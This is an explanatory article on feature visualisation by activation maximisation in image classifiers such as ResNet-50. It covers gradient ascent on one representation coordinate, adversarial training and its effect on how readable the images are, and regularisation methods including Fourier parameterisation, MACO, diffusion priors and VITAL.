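# Feature visualisation by maximising one representation coordinate, and how the prominence of an added feature is controlled

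## What is a representation coordinate, and what does it mean to maximise one?

Feature visualisation is a way of studying neural networks that classify images. A researcher picks one of the many numbers that a trained network computes internally, and a program then alters the pixels of a starting image, a little at a time, until that number is large. The finished image serves as a picture of what makes the number large. Researchers usually call these internal numbers activations, so the technique is also known as activation maximisation. If the starting image is a photograph and the program stops early, the result is the same photograph with something added, such as stripes.

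### From pixels to a representation

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, which software often scales to lie between 0 and 1. Most of what follows uses ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its input is a square image 224 pixels on a side, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The L2 distance between two images x and x′, written ‖x − x′‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

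A classifier turns the list into a label by passing it through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the products, and applies a non-linear function to the sums. In ResNet-50, that function replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights. Most of the layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image and so produce a grid of values for each pattern they test for. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 such grids, each 7 by 7. An averaging step then replaces each grid with its mean, leaving 2,048 numbers.

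Those numbers are the representation of the image, R(x). Santurkar, Engstrom and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations via Adversarial Robustness*, the central paper on the subject, follow the usual convention in defining R(x) as the activations of the penultimate layer. A coordinate is one entry of it, R(x)_i, with i running from 1 to 2,048. Only one layer remains after this, and it is linear. For each class c it computes a score

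W_1c · R(x)_1 + W_2c · R(x)_2 + … + W_2048,c · R(x)_2048 + b_c

where the W's are weights and b_c is a constant. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs, there are 1,000 classes and so 1,000 scores, which a final formula converts into probabilities. Everything complicated has happened by the time R(x) exists. If coordinate i has a large positive weight for "tiger", then raising that coordinate and leaving the others alone raises the tiger score in exact proportion.

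Each coordinate is an average over 49 positions, so it measures how strongly a pattern is present in the image but reveals very little about where. Nobody chose the pattern in advance. The training labels define what the tiger score stands for, but coordinate 1,317 has no label and may or may not correspond to something with a name.

Single coordinates may not be the right thing to look at. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the held-out images that gave the highest values of single units, then did the same for random weighted combinations of units. The groups of images for random combinations looked as coherent as those for single units. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that in their experience random combinations often look interpretable too, but less often than single units do. Both findings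 rest on people judging images by eye, so neither is conclusive.

### The input gradient and the objective

A gradient lists how fast a result changes when each of a set of adjustable numbers goes up slightly. In training, the adjustable numbers are the weights and the result is the network's error on labelled images. In visualisation, the optimisation changes the input image and keeps the weights at their trained values, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It uses the gradient of R(x)_i with respect to the pixels, called the input gradient and written ∇R(x)_i, which has 150,528 entries, one for each pixel value. A positive entry means that slightly increasing that pixel value would raise the coordinate, and a negative entry means that it would lower it. Back-propagation, the algorithm that also computes the gradients for training, computes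 all the entries in one backward pass through the network.

For a small change δ to the image, the effect on the coordinate is roughly the sum of each entry times the change at that position:

R(x + δ)_i ≈ R(x)_i + ∇R(x)_i · δ

The approximation is good only close to x. A program that wants to raise the coordinate by a lot therefore takes a short step along the gradient, computes a new gradient at the new image, and steps again. The goal of all these steps is the objective that Santurkar and colleagues use:

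maximise R(x₀ + δ)_i over δ

Here x₀ is the seed, the image where the optimisation starts. It can be random noise, plain grey or a photograph. The change δ has one number for every pixel value, and i is the coordinate the researcher picked.

For a unit in the first layer of a network, the maximising image can be found without gradient ascent. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, fix the norm of the image, ‖x‖ = ρ, because otherwise scaling the image up could increase the sum without limit. The best image is then w rescaled to norm ρ, so the visualisation is a picture of the unit's own weights. There is no such formula for a coordinate dozens of layers deep. As a function of the pixels, that coordinate can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent climbs towards one it can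 reach from the seed x₀. The result may therefore depend on x₀ as well as on i.

The objective also contains no term for whether the image looks like anything. Only the value of the coordinate counts.

### Adversarial examples and two ways of training

That omission matters because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, a network's internal numbers can be moved without changing what an image shows. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one demonstration, AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, correctly classified a series of photographs but labelled the altered versions "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

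The direction of a change matters much more here than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable, still left 51 per cent of them correctly classified. Networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained separately, on different data, also misclassified a fair share of the altered images, so the effect was not an accident of one network's training.

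Adversarial examples and feature visualisations are computed in nearly the same way. Both methods keep the network's weights fixed and use a gradient to change the pixels. An attacker increases the network's error while trying to keep the change invisible, whereas a researcher increases a coordinate and hopes for a change that people can see. If invisible changes can switch the network's output from "bus" to "ostrich", they must be changing the coordinates that the output depends on, so a very high R(x)_i does not guarantee a recognisable picture.

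One response is to alter the training. The standard objective is

minimise over θ: E[ L_θ(x, y) ]

where θ stands for all the weights, L_θ(x, y) is the loss (a measure of how wrong the network is about image x with correct label y), and E is the average over labelled images. Training of this kind lowers the average error on the images as they are. It places no direct condition on images that lie right next to them. The adversarial objective, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of robust training, inserts a second optimisation inside the average:

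minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Now the loss that counts for each photograph is the worst one to be found anywhere within distance ε of it. To do well, the network must give the right answer for the photograph and for all its near neighbours. (Mądry and colleagues themselves limited the largest change to any single pixel value. The version with the L2 distance is the one that Santurkar and colleagues use.)

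In practice the two optimisations alternate. The program first holds the weights fixed and moves each training image a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back whenever it is more than ε from the original. This is called projected gradient descent (PGD), even when the steps increase the loss. The program then holds the altered images fixed and updates the weights as usual. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit network, but according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), finding the examples took too much computation for this to be practical at the time.

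If the true worst-case loss is small, no permitted change can fool the network. However, PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss, and a higher one might exist elsewhere within the radius. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images from two small datasets. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches will not find a much higher loss, but it does not prove that none exists.

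Santurkar and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on the second objective with a radius of ε = 3. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of that size spread evenly over the image would shift each value by about 0.008, or two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A ResNet-50 with standard training classified 76.13 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly, but only 0.13 per cent when an attacker could change them by up to that radius. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 57.90 per cent on unaltered photographs and 35.16 per cent under attack. It was robust only in a relative sense, since it still misclassified nearly two thirds of the photographs under attack, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 18 points lower than the standard network's.

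### A short history

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, on networks trained without labels on 28-by-28-pixel digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. To their surprise, nine random seeds led to roughly the same pattern for most units, but this agreement broke down on 20-by-20-pixel patches. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classifiers, where they could use the labels to choose which unit to maximise. They maximised class scores minus a penalty for large pixel values. The technique reached the public in 2015 through *Inceptionism*, by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka. It started from photographs and strengthened whatever a chosen layer detected in them, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. Two weeks later the three Google engineers released their code as *DeepDream* (2015), which let the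 user choose the layer and the number of iterations. In 2017, Olah and colleagues returned to individual neurons and channels (a channel is one whole grid of the kind described above) and compared the many methods for keeping noise out of the pictures. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used adversarially trained networks instead of those methods. They maximised single coordinates directly, reported that recognisable features appeared, and used the same maximisation to add features to photographs. They revised the paper that September, and the two versions differ on how to control an added feature's prominence, meaning how strongly it shows.

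The network computes the coordinate's value, R(x)_i, but a person judges the feature's prominence by looking at the image. Adversarial examples suggest that R(x)_i can increase greatly while the image hardly changes. This raises the questions of when an image made by maximising a coordinate is meaningful and how to control the feature's prominence in it.

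## How does gradient ascent turn noise or a photograph into an image of a feature?

The program that maximises R(x₀ + δ)_i is about a dozen lines long. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras, who also worked on the central paper, released a version of it in MadryLab's *robustness package* (2019), a Python library. The user supplies a network, a starting image, a quantity to maximise, a radius, a step size and a number of steps. The program makes either adversarial examples or feature visualisations, depending on the quantity chosen.

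### The loop

The first choice is the seed, the image from which gradient ascent starts. If the seed is noise, it can be faint. *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, MadryLab's walkthrough for the library, uses a grey image in which each pixel value is 0.5 plus a random number with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Each pass through the loop begins with a forward run of the network on the current image x, which gives R(x)_i. Back-propagation then gives the input gradient, g. The program divides g by its own L2 norm so that its length is 1, multiplies it by the step size, and adds the result to the image. Two corrections follow. If the new image lies further from the seed than the radius ε, the program shrinks the whole change until its length is exactly ε, which is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. It then clips the image, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above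 1 to 1. In pseudocode, following the library's class for L2 steps:

```
x = x0                                  # the seed, values in [0, 1]
repeat 200 times:
    r = R(x)[i]                         # forward pass
    g = gradient of r with respect to x # backward pass
    x = x + step_size * g / (norm(g) + 1e-10)
    d = x - x0                          # total change so far
    if norm(d) > eps:
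        d = d * eps / norm(d)           # project to the radius
    x = clip(x0 + d, 0, 1)              # keep a valid image
return x
```

The tiny constant 1e-10 prevents a division by zero.

Suppose one pass starts with an image that has only two pixel values, (0.50, 0.95), and that the gradient is (0.03, 0.04) and the step size is 0.1. The gradient has norm 0.05, so the unit gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the step is (0.06, 0.08). The step changes the image to (0.56, 1.03), and clipping to the permitted range changes it to (0.56, 1.00). The image has moved by about 0.078, which is less than the step size because clipping reduced the second value's increase from 0.08 to 0.05.

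The scaling keeps the gradient's direction but discards its size, so the same step size can work for every coordinate, even if some respond to pixel changes far more strongly than others. The library also offers unscaled steps, which need separate tuning. In MadryLab's example, the step size rises from 1 for scaled steps on pixels to 5,000 for unscaled steps on the image's Fourier frequencies, although some of that increase may come from the change from pixels to frequencies.

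Steps of fixed length can overshoot a peak, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near it but the step does not, and R(x)_i can then fall. According to MadryLab's *robustness.attacker module*, the reference page for this code, the library by default returns the best image found along the way, which may not be the last one. The attack loop in thu-ml's *Source code for ares.utils.adv*, from a different robustness library, has the same option and also computes the gradient, compares the image with the best so far, takes a step and then projects, in that order. Anyone who wants the image after exactly 50 steps has to switch the option off.

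Clipping the image after the radius correction cannot push it back outside the radius. The seed's values all lie between 0 and 1, so moving an out-of-range value to the nearest permitted one always brings it closer to the seed.

### A coordinate stuck at zero

For some combinations of seed and coordinate, this loop does nothing at all. The last operation before the averaging step in ResNet-50 is a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, or max(0, x) in the notation of PyTorch's *ReLU*. Let z_p be the value at grid position p just before that function. Then

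R(x)_i = (1/49) · Σ_p max(0, z_p)

where the sum runs over the 49 positions of the 7-by-7 grid. If z_p is negative at every position, the coordinate is zero. It also stays at zero when one of the z_p rises from −0.20 to −0.19, so the gradient is zero for all 150,528 pixel values. The program divides zero by 1e-10, adds zero to the image, and after 200 passes returns the seed unchanged. Practitioners call a ReLU in this state dead. Here it need only be dead for one image: the same coordinate may respond strongly to another seed.

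The library's remedy is an option called fake_relu, which MadryLab describes as useful for activation maximisation. With it on, the forward pass still applies max(0, x), so the program computes the true value of the coordinate. The backward pass treats the last ReLU as if it had passed its input through unchanged. Each of the 49 positions then contributes to the gradient with weight 1/49, whether its z_p is positive or negative. The steps raise the z_p values until one crosses zero, after which R(x)_i rises too.

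The program now follows the gradient of a different quantity, the average of the z_p before the ReLU. For a live coordinate, this gradient can differ in direction from the true one. If a photograph activates the coordinate at three positions, only those three contribute to the true gradient, while all 49 contribute to the substitute. A step may then raise z_p at the inactive positions and lower it at the active ones, so that R(x)_i falls for a while. The library's second option, no_relu, returns the values from before the ReLU. This makes the forward and backward passes agree, but the program then no longer maximises the number that the final layer receives.

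### How far the image can travel

For their visualisations, Santurkar and colleagues set the radius to 1,000, the number of steps to 200 and the step size to 1. They used these settings on both the full ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet, a subset they had grouped into nine broad animal classes.

A radius of 1,000 has no effect for images of this size. Each image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Two images are furthest apart when they differ by 1 in every value, as all black and all white do, and the distance between them is then √150,528, or about 388. From a mid-grey seed, the image can move at most half that distance, about 194. Since clipping keeps every value between 0 and 1, the image can never be more than 388 from its seed, and the projection line in the pseudocode never changes anything. With these settings, the L2 method differs from the library's "unconstrained" method only in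 scaling the gradient.

The steps limit how far the image can move from its seed. Two hundred steps of length 1 can move it a distance of at most 200. The table compares this limit with some other distances for a 224-by-224 colour image.

| Distance | L2 |
|---|---|
| Radius in adversarial training | 3 |
| Plain grey to grey with noise of standard deviation 0.05 | about 19 |
| Mid-grey to uniform random noise | about 112 |
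| One uniform noise image to another | about 158 |
| Mid-grey to any corner of the cube | about 194 |
| Longest path in 200 steps of length 1 | 200 |
| Longest distance between two valid images | about 388 |
| Radius in visualisation | 1,000 |

One step, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by 1/388, or about 0.0026, which is less than one level on the scale from 0 to 255. If all 200 steps went in the same direction, they would shift each value by about 0.52, enough to turn mid-grey into black or white. The image normally ends up closer to its seed because clipping shortens some steps and the gradient changes direction between steps. If the 200 directions were at right angles to each other, the image would finish only √200, or about 14, from where it began. The settings therefore largely determine the length of the path, but the distance from start to finish depends on how consistent the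 gradients are.

The radius does matter in training, where Santurkar and colleagues ran the inner search for 7 steps of 0.5 with a radius of 3. Without that limit, the steps could cover 3.5. The visualisation path can be about 67 times as long as the radius. From the fourth step onwards, an image that started as a training photograph may be outside the neighbourhood that adversarial training covered, and an image that started as noise was never inside such a neighbourhood. Any effect of adversarial training on these images therefore occurs mostly at distances that the training never tested.

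The effect of these settings depends on the image resolution. CIFAR-10, the dataset in the library's walkthrough, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, so its cube has a diagonal of only 55. A step of length 1 there shifts each value by 0.018 on average, seven times as much as on ImageNet.

### Why the pattern repeats

Images made this way often show the same motif many times, and the averaging step explains much of this. Suppose a pattern raises the value at one grid position to 10 and leaves the other 48 at zero. The coordinate is then 10/49, or about 0.2. If the pattern appears at every position, the coordinate is 10. A second copy adds as much as the first, and the objective does not penalise repetition.

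A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so a patch of stripes that activates the channel in the top left corner will generally also activate it in the bottom right, apart from edge effects. The optimisation therefore doesn't have to find the pattern separately for each place. Neighbouring grid positions correspond to points 32 pixels apart, but each responds to a much larger area of the image, so copies of the pattern overlap and can merge into a continuous texture. The fake_relu option probably strengthens this repetition, since it sends gradient through positions where the pattern has not yet appeared.

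Repetition also occurs in other convolutional networks. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on four networks. For MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the images for the classes "ladybug" and "monarch butterfly" contained several ladybugs or butterflies, and many channels in the middle and deep layers produced tilings such as honeycombs and grids. Zhu and Cangelosi read the clusters as a sign that MobileNet relies on local features. That may be right, but an objective that adds up evidence over positions would favour multiple copies anyway. A picture covered in eyes is therefore no evidence that the coordinate responds to large numbers of eyes in photographs, and a single eye may also raise it, though by less.

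### Other quantities to maximise

The loop can maximise any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the pixels, and the choice of quantity affects the resulting image. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, describes the main options. In the table, a_p is the value of one channel at grid position p, after the ReLU.

| Objective | Quantity | Where the increase can come from |
|---|---|---|
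| Neuron | a_p at one position | The pattern in one place |
| Channel | a_p over all positions, in any layer | The pattern anywhere |
| Coordinate | Average of a_p, last convolutional stage | The pattern anywhere |
| Class logit | Weighted sum of all 2,048 coordinates | Many patterns together |
| Class probability | One logit relative to the other 999 | The class's patterns, or fewer signs of other classes |

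A coordinate is thus the channel objective applied to the last convolutional stage. The loop above works the same with the sum or the average, because scaling the gradient to unit length removes the factor of 49. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images. DeepDream instead used the sum of the squares of all values in a layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so values that are already large are increased most strongly, which is why DeepDream exaggerates whatever the layer detects in a photograph.

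The gradient of a class logit (the class score from the last layer) is the sum of the gradients of all 2,048 coordinates, each multiplied by its weight for that class. Maximising the tiger logit therefore raises the coordinates with positive tiger weights and lowers those with negative ones, as far as zero. The resulting image mixes the patterns that count in favour of "tiger", and it does not show which coordinate contributed which part. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), from the same group, generates images by gradient ascent on the class scores of a robust network. Maximising a single coordinate is better for studying the parts of a representation, but it does not isolate one part completely, because the other 2,047 coordinates are left out of the objective and still change as the pixels do.

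Class probability is the least convenient of these. The probability of class c is

exp(s_c) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_1000))

where s_c is the logit of class c. It can rise because s_c goes up or because the other logits go down, so, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out, a high probability does not imply a high logit. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, logits give better-looking images. They mention in *Feature Visualization* that the usual explanation is the one just given, but that the probability may simply be harder to optimise.

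### Local maxima and the choice of seed

A coordinate of a deep network's representation can have many peaks, so gradient ascent reaches at best a local maximum, an image for which no small change increases the coordinate. Santurkar and colleagues therefore describe their images as "(locally)" maximising a coordinate.

The seed influences which peak the image moves towards, in large part because of the ReLUs inside the network. The fake_relu option affects only the last ReLU. The earlier ones still block the gradient wherever their input is negative, so the gradient at a given image passes only through units that the image already activates. A photograph of a dog and a field of noise activate different units, so the first step for the same coordinate can point in quite different directions, and each step changes where the next one starts. Changing the variables being optimised, for example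 to a Fourier parameterisation, can also send the same seed to a different peak.

A run may also end before it reaches any peak. Olah and colleagues optimised their images for 2,560 steps with Adam, a method that adapts the step for each variable separately. Results seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so they concluded that the process had not converged. Two hundred fixed steps are unlikely to converge either. The image from such a run may keep much of the seed because the steps did not remove it. This is a defect when the aim is to find the image that maximises the coordinate, but it is essential when adding a feature to a photograph.

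Different peaks can show different things. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimised several images at once for a single channel and added a term that favoured differences between them. One channel then produced several kinds of ball, and another produced cats, foxes and cars. They warn that the extra term can introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, so not all of the variety comes from the network. Earlier, Nguyen, Yosinski and collaborators had changed only the starting images. They searched the dataset for varied examples that activated a unit and started one run from each, hoping that each run would produce an image of the same kind as its starting example. Olah and colleagues judge that this had limited success.

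Repeating the run with a different seed shows the seed's influence, and Santurkar and colleagues arranged their figures to allow this comparison. Each row starts from one randomly chosen seed and each column maximises one coordinate, so images in a column differ because of the seed and images in a row differ because of the coordinate.

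## Why does a standard network produce noise, and what do regularisers repair?

In a network with only standard training, the loop usually raises the chosen coordinate but fails to produce a readable picture. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, the September revision of the central paper, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found it easy to make images with a large R(x)_i in such networks, but the images tended to look meaningless and often still resembled the seed. Those that had visibly changed tended to contain abstract patterns that are hard to make out.

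The same thing happens with the whole representation. In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated photographs, x₁ and x₂, and altered the first to minimise

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂ over δ

In standard networks, the altered x₁ had almost the same representation as x₂ but looked nearly identical to the original x₁. If a program can move all 2,048 coordinates to the values of another photograph without a visible change, it can unsurprisingly raise one of them.

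Small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in the coordinate. Suppose every entry of the input gradient has magnitude 0.01, and there are 150,528 entries. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the coordinate, which is less than three levels on the scale from 0 to 255, would raise it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, as far as the linear approximation holds. If the signs of the entries vary from pixel to pixel, a viewer sees at most a faint grain.

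### Where the high-frequency patterns come from

Longer optimisation runs visibly change the image, mostly by adding high-frequency patterns, which alternate over a few pixels. Olah and colleagues report in *Feature Visualization* that tuning the step size does not remove these patterns. Some of what the unit really detects tends to appear after enough steps, but the noise dominates it.

These noise patterns are not fully understood, but strided convolutions and pooling seem to be an important cause. A layer with stride 2 moves its window two positions at a time, which halves the width of the grid. If the window is three values wide, it covers values 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so value 3 lies in two windows and value 4 in only one. In two dimensions, a value lies in one, two or four windows. If all windows send back the same gradient, its size at the input alternates between 1, 2 and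 4 in a checkerboard pattern. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven because it passes gradient only to the largest value in each window. ResNet-50 halves its grid five times between the 224-pixel image and the final 7-by-7 grid, and each halving can add another pattern.

This explains why the noise often looks like a regular grid, but it can't be the whole cause. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 has the same strides as a standard one, but its images are recognisable without any regulariser. Vision transformers also produce the noise. These networks cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, turn each patch into a vector, and combine information from all the vectors using attention. The patches don't overlap, so every pixel lies in exactly one patch.

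The other proposed cause, which is also the one behind adversarial examples, is that many faint patterns not found in photographs happen to raise a given coordinate. Zhu and Cangelosi add that the input gradient often has large high-frequency components, whereas natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. They also cite evidence that high-frequency patterns people do not recognise can help networks classify well. If so, some of the noise is part of what the coordinate responds to, and removing it also removes information about the network.

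The problem persists with newer targets. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the similarity between a layer's activations and a vector that stands for a concept such as "boat", and reports that doing this naively still often produces high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples.

### Penalties, blurring and random transformations

A regulariser is anything added to the optimisation to make its result look more natural. The simplest kind is a penalty P(x), with a weight λ that sets its strength:

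maximise R(x)_i − λ · P(x) over x

A common choice is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. *Hypersolid* (2026) uses this form to suppress noise and checkerboards when reconstructing images from their representations:

TV(x) = Σ ( |x_{a+1,b} − x_{a,b}| + |x_{a,b+1} − x_{a,b}| )

where a and b number the rows and columns. Consider a single-channel image, 224 pixels square. One sharp edge from black to white down the middle has a total variation of 224. A checkerboard that alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, which is almost invisible, has one of about 2,000, because it has a small difference at each of 99,904 neighbouring pairs. The penalty therefore acts mainly on noise, as intended. But black and white stripes four pixels wide have a total variation of 12,320, so the penalty would discourage a fine zebra pattern even more than the checkerboard. *Feature Visualization*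 names this as the weakness of the whole family: it suppresses real edges and textures along with the noise.

Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect as penalising high frequencies. A blur multiplies the strength of each frequency by a factor below 1, which is smaller for higher frequencies. A gradient step on a penalty of the form ½ Σ c_f |z_f|², where z_f is the strength of frequency f, multiplies z_f by 1 − ηc_f, where η is the step size. The two operations are therefore the same for suitable constants c_f. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but preserves edges, does somewhat less damage than a plain blur.

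Random transformations work differently. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that over many steps it follows the objective

maximise E_τ[ R(τ(x))_i ] over x

where τ is a random transformation and E_τ the average over them. A one-pixel shift turns a fine checkerboard into its own negative, so whatever the pattern gains at one position it tends to lose at the next. The same shift hardly affects a stripe 30 pixels wide. Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and then cropped off the padding.

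These methods are still used, often together. *SALVE* (2025) maximises an activation minus a total-variation term and a penalty on the squared norm ‖x‖², and randomly transforms the image at every step.

### Optimising frequencies instead of pixels

The Fourier transform, F, rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). *Feature Visualization* makes the strengths of the waves the variables of the optimisation, after scaling them. In the notation of Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, the objective is

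maximise R( F⁻¹(w ⊙ z) )_i over z

Here z holds one complex number per frequency, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, and w ⊙ z multiplies each entry of z by a fixed weight. The weight is roughly 1/f for frequency f, because the amplitude of the waves in natural photographs falls at about that rate as frequency rises.

In plain gradient ascent, the weight scales both the gradient that reaches z and the resulting change in z when z is converted back to the image. For the same gradient, a wave with 100 cycles across the image therefore grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle. With Adam, which cancels the scaling of the gradient, the ratio is about 100. Fine noise can still form, but only if the gradient consistently points towards it over many steps.

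Olah and colleagues treated colour similarly, because red, green and blue rise and fall together in most photographs. They measured these correlations in the training images, factored the resulting matrix C as LLᵀ (a Cholesky decomposition), and optimised new variables u, with colour = L·u. A step in the first variable changes all three colours together, so it mostly brightens or darkens the pixel.

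Changing variables to improve gradient ascent is called preconditioning. Olah and colleagues thought the resulting images looked much better and developed faster, but noted that fair comparisons are hard because each version needs its own settings. A related technique filters the gradient directly. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) divides the gradient's spectrum by frequency at each step to visualise features inside image generators.

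The benefit of the Fourier form comes from the frequency weights. An unweighted Fourier transform only rotates and uniformly rescales the space of images, so plain gradient ascent follows the same path as it does on pixels, once the step size is adjusted. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise, but the algorithm they print has no weights. If they used it as printed, their improvement must come from something else, most likely the random shifts, rotations and rescaling it also applies.

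### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

According to Fel and colleagues, the Fourier method fails on large modern networks no matter how many transformations are added. They used the method to maximise the class logits of a vision transformer, averaged the spectra of the resulting images, and found far more energy at high frequencies than in ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

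Their remedy, called MACO, takes the magnitudes out of the optimisation. They write each Fourier coefficient as r·e^{iφ}, fix r at its average over natural images, and optimise only the phase φ:

maximise E_τ[ R( τ( F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}) ) )_i ] over φ

Here i is the imaginary unit. The choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two transformations, added noise and random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average. It also gives every image almost the same norm, because the magnitudes determine the sum of the squared pixel values. However, it does not guarantee a natural image, because an image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like clouds.

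Fel and colleagues compared 500 class images per method on three networks. Their plausibility score measures how far an image lies from photographs of its class inside the network, and lower is better. For a vision transformer, MACO scored 1,097 and the Fourier method 1,817. The gap was much smaller on FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. MACO scored 241.7 against the Fourier method's 257.8 for that transformer, and 312.7 against 318.2 for a ResNet. Six other classifiers assigned the ResNet's MACO images to the intended class 82 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the Fourier images. In a test with 174 participants, people also predicted the networks' responses better with MACO.

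When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's crops and noise on a third network, the average logit rose from 5.05 to 11.7 and FID worsened from 208 to 325. Removing the transformations from the Fourier method raised its logit from 3.22 to 12.4 and also worsened its FID. The regularisers therefore make the image more natural but reduce the activation by more than half.

### Learned generators

A stronger approach is to learn from data what images look like. One version uses a generator G, a network that turns a short vector u into a realistic image, and searches over the vectors:

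maximise R(G(u))_i over u

Another approach keeps the pixels as variables and adds the log-probability of the image under a learned model, so the objective becomes R(x)_i + log p(x). *Feature Visualization* says learned priors give the most photorealistic images, but warns that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

Recent versions use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small denoising steps. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, do not look for one best image. They draw samples from

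q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p is the diffusion model's distribution of images, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. At each denoising step, the program adds a small push along the gradient of s.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 features of a large convolutional version of DINOv3. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They tuned MACO and the diffusion method to reach similar activations, 16.5 and 16.2 on average. Human raters then scored how clear a concept each set of images showed, from 1 to 4, and gave the diffusion images 2.92 and the MACO images 1.92. There were only four raters, and the clarity they rewarded comes partly from the diffusion model itself. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image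 prior may hide evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural.

### Matching photographs: VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match an image to reference photographs instead of maximising the activation. They choose 50 photographs and optimise the image until the activations it causes in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the photographs. For a class, the references are random training images of that class. For a single channel inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most.

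The program compares distributions by sorting. Suppose that a channel has the values (9, 2, 8, 7) at four positions in the generated image, and that the values from the reference photographs, sorted and then averaged, are (9, 1, 0, 0). The program gives the largest generated value the target 9, the second largest the target 1, and the others 0, so the targets are (9, 0, 1, 0). The loss is the mean squared difference, here 25.5. This discourages repetition, because an image that activates a channel strongly in three places is penalised if the photographs do so in only one. For channels inside the network, the method also weights the activations by how much they contribute to the channel, so that grass behind a dog does not end up in a picture of a dog's ear. The objective also includes small penalties on total variation and the norm.

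Görgün and colleagues measured how often the visualised network and CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, each assigned the images to their intended classes. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses feature statistics but could not handle transformers.

| Images | ResNet-50, own class | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, own class | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
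| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

Participants in a 58-person study also found the VITAL images easier to understand. But the CLIP score is higher for images that resemble photographs of the class, and VITAL is the only method in the table that copies its statistics from a chosen set of such photographs. DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL on two networks, including ResNet-50.

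The supplement to *VITAL* reports a test on 90 channels inside ResNet-50, which is more relevant to coordinates. It compares each generated image with the 50 photographs that activate the channel most. MACO images activated the channel more than the photograph in about 26 per cent of pairs, Fourier images in 31 per cent and VITAL images in 56 per cent. MACO and Fourier, the two methods that aim to maximise the activation, therefore usually produced images that activated the channel less than the best photographs did. Their constraints and transformations limit the activation, as the logits in the MACO experiment also suggest.

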